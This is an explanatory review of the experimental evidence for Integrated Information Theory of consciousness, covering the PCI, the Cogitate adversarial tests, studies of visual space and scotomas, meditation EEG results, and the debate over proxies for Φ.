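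The proposal about badness is the hardest to accept. Categorizing something as "bad" seems different from suffering, and a newborn baby can presumably suffer before it has much of a concept of badness or of itself. IIT's proponents could reply that their concepts don't require language or judgement, and that having a concept in an experience is itself a way of feeling. But they would then need to explain why the concept "bad" hurts when it is bound to a burning sensation but not when someone calmly reads about a bad harvest. The difference would have to lie in how the components are related, and the outline doesn't specify those relations.

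### Does reversing the method weaken the test?

With space and time, researchers can describe an experience, calculate a structure and check whether the two match. If a grid had turned out to have no distinctions of intermediate size, for example, IIT could not have explained why a wall feels extended. This comparison is the most direct test of the identity between experience and structure, but it can't be used for colour, because introspection reveals no internal parts to compare with a kernel.

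Tononi and Boly call the reversed reasoning "inference from a good explanation". They think that if the identity succeeds where people can check it, it is reasonable to trust it where they can't. Scientists often reason this way. Chemists, for example, worked out the structure of molecules long before anyone could see one, but they had many successful predictions to rely on. IIT has a detailed account of space, a partial account of time and an outline for objects, which is little support for a conclusion about every quality of experience.

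The reversed method can still produce evidence, mainly through interventions. Suppose a researcher calculated in advance that strengthening one connection in a clique would make its kernel for red more like its kernel for orange. If people then saw red things as more orange, even though their neurons fired exactly as before, this would strongly support IIT, because theories that explain colour by neural activity predict no change.

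A failure would be harder to interpret, because the researcher might have the wrong model of the circuit, the wrong measure of similarity or the wrong theory, and introspection couldn't show which. Grasso and colleagues accept that IIT's proponents must eventually check these structures against experiences that are hard to examine. Until someone does so, a calculated kernel for red would show what IIT implies about red, but couldn't count as further evidence for the theory.

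## Has the link between structure and experience been tested?

An experiment could support three parts of IIT. It could support the postulates, by showing that the brain areas and states that satisfy them are the conscious ones. It could support the explanatory identity, by showing that a change in causal structure changes how an experience feels. Or it could support the mathematics, by showing that experience follows φ and Φ more closely than it follows other measures. Most of the evidence so far concerns the postulates. Researchers have begun to test the identity, mainly with the experience of space, but nobody has tested the current formulas.

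### Which parts of the brain, and when?

Widespread damage to the posterior and central cortex can directly affect consciousness, but widespread damage to the cerebellum does not. Tononi and Boly attribute this difference to wiring. The cerebellum consists of small, largely independent zones that pass signals one way, unlike the grids of the cortex. Cutting between those zones would destroy little information, so the cerebellum can't form a large complex.

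Proponents of the theory explain dreamless sleep in a similar way. The cortex stays active, but neurons that fire soon fall silent for tens to hundreds of milliseconds, almost regardless of their input. If most inputs lead to the same result, the state of the system has little effect on what happens next, and integrated information falls sharply.

Both explanations only weakly support the information and integration postulates. Tononi already knew about the cerebellum and sleep in 2004 and designed the theory to account for them. A global workspace theorist could also say that the cerebellum doesn't broadcast information across the cortex.

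The *perturbational complexity index* (PCI) provides better evidence, because researchers developed it with IIT's requirements in mind and then tried it on many people. They stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the response with EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp. The index is high if the response both spreads widely and varies from place to place. PCI was high when people were awake or dreaming, including during vivid dreams under the anaesthetic ketamine, and low during dreamless sleep or anaesthesia. Doctors have also used it to assess brain-injured patients who can't respond.

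These results fit the same two postulates, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the results are equally compatible with weaker versions of IIT and arguably with global workspace theory. A workspace that broadcasts information would also produce widespread, varied responses when it was working.

### The Cogitate experiments

Researchers rarely test theories of consciousness against each other. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a survey in which only 7 per cent of experiments tested more than one theory, and only 15 per cent ended up challenging a theory. The Cogitate consortium tried to do better. Proponents of IIT and global workspace theory agreed on predictions in advance, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

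*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields), and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. IIT's proponents expected the main complex to lie mostly in the posterior cortex, while global workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex a central role.

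IIT's first prediction was that signals from the posterior cortex would reveal the most about what a person was seeing. In recordings from the implanted electrodes, a computer could distinguish faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy using posterior signals and about 70 per cent using prefrontal ones. It could also tell which way a face was turned from posterior signals, but not from prefrontal ones. Adding the prefrontal signals to the posterior ones didn't improve accuracy, but both theories had allowed for that. IIT's proponents didn't treat this prediction as critical, because what an outside observer can decode is different from what a system specifies for itself.

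The second prediction was that posterior activity would last as long as the image. It did at 25 of 657 posterior electrodes, and at 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. Information about the identity of objects also lasted, while information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, contrary to IIT's prediction. The workspace theory did worse on this test. Its proponents expected a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern in the main analysis.

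IIT's third prediction failed. Its proponents expected areas that respond to faces or objects to stay synchronized with the earliest visual areas, V1 and V2, for as long as the person saw the image. They expected this synchrony in the *gamma* range, fast rhythms closely linked to neurons' firing. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony at lower frequencies, and the brain's initial response to the image explained most of it. A different measure showed gamma-range connections between object-selective sites and V1/V2, but these were also brief.

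The successes bear on the postulates, but they don't favour IIT over every rival. Theories that attribute consciousness to local feedback within the visual cortex also predict that the posterior cortex matters most. The failure bears more directly on the explanatory identity, because the synchrony was supposed to reflect the relations that bind a face's features to the concept of a face. IIT's proponents replied that only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in V1 or V2, and that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies. The first point is fair, though magnetoencephalography didn't show lasting gamma synchrony either. Accepting the second would mean changing the prediction after seeing the data.

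Nobody calculated from a cause–effect structure how much synchrony there should be, so the failure is mainly evidence against the assumption that relations produce lasting gamma synchrony. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers will record from monkeys and mice with much finer electrodes. They will also stimulate the prefrontal cortex in monkeys and silence it in mice to test more directly whether perception depends on that region.

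### Making distances look shorter

In *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) tested the prediction that stronger connections within a grid change how space feels. Their participants were 30 healthy adults. In each training session, two dots flashed together about every 0.4 seconds for two minutes, one above the other on the right side of the screen. Similar training strengthens sideways connections between neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Before and after training, participants compared the distance between two dots on the trained side with that between two dots on the untrained side.

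Song and colleagues varied the distance between the flashing dots from 3.2 to 5.6 degrees of visual angle. They expected the training to work best at an intermediate distance, because dots too close together activate overlapping groups of neurons, and dots too far apart activate groups that the connections don't reach far enough to link. The effect was largest at 4.4 degrees, where the dots looked 3.5 per cent closer together after training. That is about 0.15 degrees, a small fraction of a fingernail's width at arm's length.

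Song and colleagues also report a contraction of 7.2 per cent at each participant's own best distance. This figure is probably too high, because choosing the best of seven noisy measurements for each person tends to exaggerate the effect. Distances between untrained dots just outside the trained ones also shrank, by 4.2 and 3.6 per cent. This matters because IIT's proponents expected a local change in the grid to affect the larger space around it.

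Song and colleagues didn't measure the connections, and they acknowledge that the training might have changed attention, incoming signals from the eyes, or feedback from other areas. They argue that such changes wouldn't explain why an intermediate distance worked best. This makes their explanation plausible, but the evidence supports only the claim that sideways connections affect perceived distance, which someone could accept without accepting IIT. For example, a theorist who thinks the brain infers distances could say that the brain learns to treat dots that always flash together as belonging together.

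Tononi and Boly draw the stronger conclusion that experience changed even though the activity triggered by the untrained dots was "presumably unchanged". Nobody checked this, and it can't be true of the whole brain. Participants gave different answers after training, so the activity that produced those answers must have changed.

### Space around a gap

A second collaboration, Intrepid, compares IIT with two theories on which perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. *Active inference* emphasizes actions that reduce uncertainty, such as moving the eyes or shifting attention. *Neurorepresentationalism* emphasizes combining information from many senses and brain areas. Proponents of all three theories compared them in Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*. The group had also preregistered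 its predictions, which Umberto Olcese and colleagues set out in a 2024 document. Three of the experiments concern space:

| Experiment | IIT | Active inference | Neurorepresentationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging distances across a gap in vision caused by brain damage | They look shorter | No consistent change | No change, or slightly shorter |
| Judging distances across the natural blind spot | They look different, probably shorter | No change on average, but less consistent judgements | Little or no change |
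| Disabling silent visual neurons in mice | Mice can't locate stimuli on the affected side | Judgements may become faster, better or worse, but mice don't lose that side | No change, unless the neurons were affecting other areas |

*Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes the study of patients with brain damage. A *scotoma* is a region where a person can't see. According to IIT, damage to the visual cortex removes part of the grid, and therefore part of the felt space. Patients will compare two dots on opposite sides of the scotoma with two dots in an area where they see normally. If part of the felt space is missing, the dots on opposite sides of the scotoma should look closer together than they are. Patients who can see all the way around their scotoma will also compare the sizes of shapes that surround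 it.

The researchers hope to test 24 patients in each group and a similar number of people without scotomas. They will classify each patient separately because injuries vary. A clear contraction in most patients would favour IIT, no contraction in most would favour active inference, and a mixture would fit neurorepresentationalism best. There is already a hint of contraction in reports of a "thin man" effect, in which things that span a scotoma look compressed, but the one earlier attempt to assess the extent of space across such a gap included only two patients. Haun and colleagues were still collecting data in November 2026.

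This is a good test because the theories' predictions differ in direction. A modest contraction would be harder to interpret, since neurorepresentationalism is compatible with one and IIT's proponents haven't said how large the contraction should be. Patients also learn about their scotomas over time and might correct for the missing space when they judge distances, so their judgements could be accurate even if their experience was contracted.

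In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments on the blind spot, the small region in each eye's view for which there are no light receptors. They planned to test 32 people with normal vision in each experiment, one on distance, one on size and one on the curvature of motion. Earlier studies found little or no distortion around the blind spot, so IIT's prediction is fairly risky. They expected results by the end of 2025, but none seem to have been published.

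### Can silent neurons contribute to experience?

In 2024, Melanie Boly and colleagues explored IIT's prediction that a silent but functional cortex would support an experience of empty space. They recorded EEG from trained meditators in "pure presence", a state that practitioners typically describe as vast and often luminous. Tononi and Boly report that EEG power was lower across a broad range of frequencies during pure presence than during mind-wandering and other states. The drop was largest in the gamma range, which suggests that neurons were firing less.

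Tononi and Boly call the study exploratory. Pure presence is hard to achieve, especially in a laboratory, and tension in the muscles of the head can also produce gamma signals. If meditators relaxed these muscles, gamma power could fall without any change in the brain.

Other studies give a mixed picture. *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation* (Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) also associates "thoughtless emptiness" with reduced activity, based on recordings from 50 people with different levels of meditation experience. *Arousal vs. Relaxation* (2014) found less gamma power than at rest during two Tibetan Buddhist practices. One was Rig-pa, which is close to pure presence, but the other was Deity meditation, in which people visualize a detailed figure and IIT would not lead us to expect a quiet cortex. *Simultaneous enhancement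 of stimulus-induced and stimulus-free gamma in open-eye meditators* (2026) found more gamma power in long-term meditators than in other people. It compares people rather than states, so it doesn't contradict Boly's result, but it shows that meditation has no single effect on gamma.

Even a reliable drop in gamma power wouldn't show that silent neurons contribute to experience. EEG can show that the cortex is less active but not that it is silent, so a rival theorist could attribute pure presence to the remaining activity.

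*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a more direct test in mice. Each mouse will see two striped patches, one on each side, and lick left or right to show where the midpoint between them lies. On some trials, the researchers will use light to disable the parts of V1 in one hemisphere that aren't responding to the patches. The light will stay on for the first 200 milliseconds, while the mouse is perceiving the patches but before widespread activity related to its response begins. The researchers can also change the background on the screen to vary how active those parts are to begin with. In pilot recordings from two mice, a grey background kept V1 activity statistically indistinguishable from zero.

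The experiment could count against IIT, whose proponents have predicted a change in behaviour, but it could hardly confirm that silent neurons matter. If the disabled neurons would have stayed silent anyway, they would have sent no signals, so disabling them changes nothing for any other neuron and the mouse licks the same way. If the mouse licks differently, some of the neurons would probably have fired after all, and neurorepresentationalism could explain that too.

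If the mice behave normally, IIT's proponents could still say that the animals' experience changed, since Grasso and colleagues' simulated map located a dot without a grid. That reply would protect the theory, but it would also mean that the experiment couldn't test it. The philosopher Gary Bartlett argued in 2022 that no valid test of such predictions is possible. He seems to be right about completely silent neurons, because any report depends on activity. This is a practical version of the gap between experience and behaviour that the unfolding argument relies on.

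### What stands in for Φ?

None of these experiments measured Φ. Calculating Φ for a brain would take far too much computation, and Barrett and colleagues argue that it has no definite value there because brain dynamics have memory.

For the same reason, they object when IIT's proponents describe measures such as PCI as *approximations* to Φ. A rocket's path calculated from Newton's theory of gravity counts as an approximation because physicists can calculate how far it might differ from the path given by Einstein's theory. Nobody can calculate how far PCI might be from a brain's Φ. Barrett and colleagues therefore call such measures *proxies*, and note that they reflect at most two of the theory's six basic properties of experience. In small networks of logic gates, researchers have related PCI to an earlier version of Φ. But when other researchers applied several proxies to the same simple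 models, the proxies often changed in opposite directions, so a result obtained with one might not hold for another, let alone for Φ.

*Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* (2017) comes closest to testing the mathematics. Researchers recorded from electrodes on patients' brains and used flashing patterns to hide images, so that what the patients saw could differ from what was on the screen. They calculated patterns of integrated information across groups of electrodes. These patterns matched what the patients saw more closely than did patterns based on two measures that ignore integration.

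This result supports the idea that the structure of integrated information reflects the content of experience, and the study compared IIT's kind of measure with alternatives. But the researchers calculated the patterns from recorded signals, whereas IIT requires knowing how a system would respond to every possible intervention. Each electrode also picks up signals from many neurons. A theory that perception depends on interactions between brain areas could predict a similar advantage without claiming that those interactions are identical to experience.

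The experiments do little to constrain IIT's formulas. The formulas were revised in 2025, but IIT's proponents still make the same main predictions about the posterior cortex, contracted space and silent neurons. We therefore can't use results that fit those predictions to determine which formula is right.

Tononi and Boly make one prediction that depends more closely on finding a maximum of φ. They think that if surgeons gradually weakened the connections between the two halves of the brain, one consciousness would suddenly become two after a minor change in communication between the halves. A theory without IIT's exclusion postulate could more naturally allow a gradual division. But such a small change might hardly affect what the person said or did, so an observer could easily miss the moment of the split.

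### Have such theories earned support?

Barrett and colleagues find the results encouraging but conclude that the evidence doesn't distinguish the full theory from weaker versions. They are agnostic about whether anyone can make the theory's mathematics well defined for real physical systems.

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen are harsher. In a 2026 article in *Neuron*, they ask whether grand theories of consciousness have proved their worth, and their answer is no, according to *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026). They argue that such theories are too flexible to fail decisively, because proponents can dismiss a negative finding as a problem of "implementation". They also think careful experiments have done more for the field. Owen's team, for example, started from a practical question about brain scans when they ran the tennis experiment with an unresponsive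 patient, and did not rely on IIT or any of its rivals.

The charge that IIT is too flexible is partly fair. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that a theorist could respond to bad results by revising the proposed brain areas while keeping the mathematical core. IIT's proponents did something similar when they suggested looking for synchrony at other frequencies. But saying that the theory has contributed little goes too far. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone developing PCI without some version of IIT, and PCI can help doctors assess patients who are unable to follow an instruction to imagine tennis. PCI's usefulness doesn't show that IIT is true, but it is evidence against the claim that theories of this kind only get in the way of good experiments.
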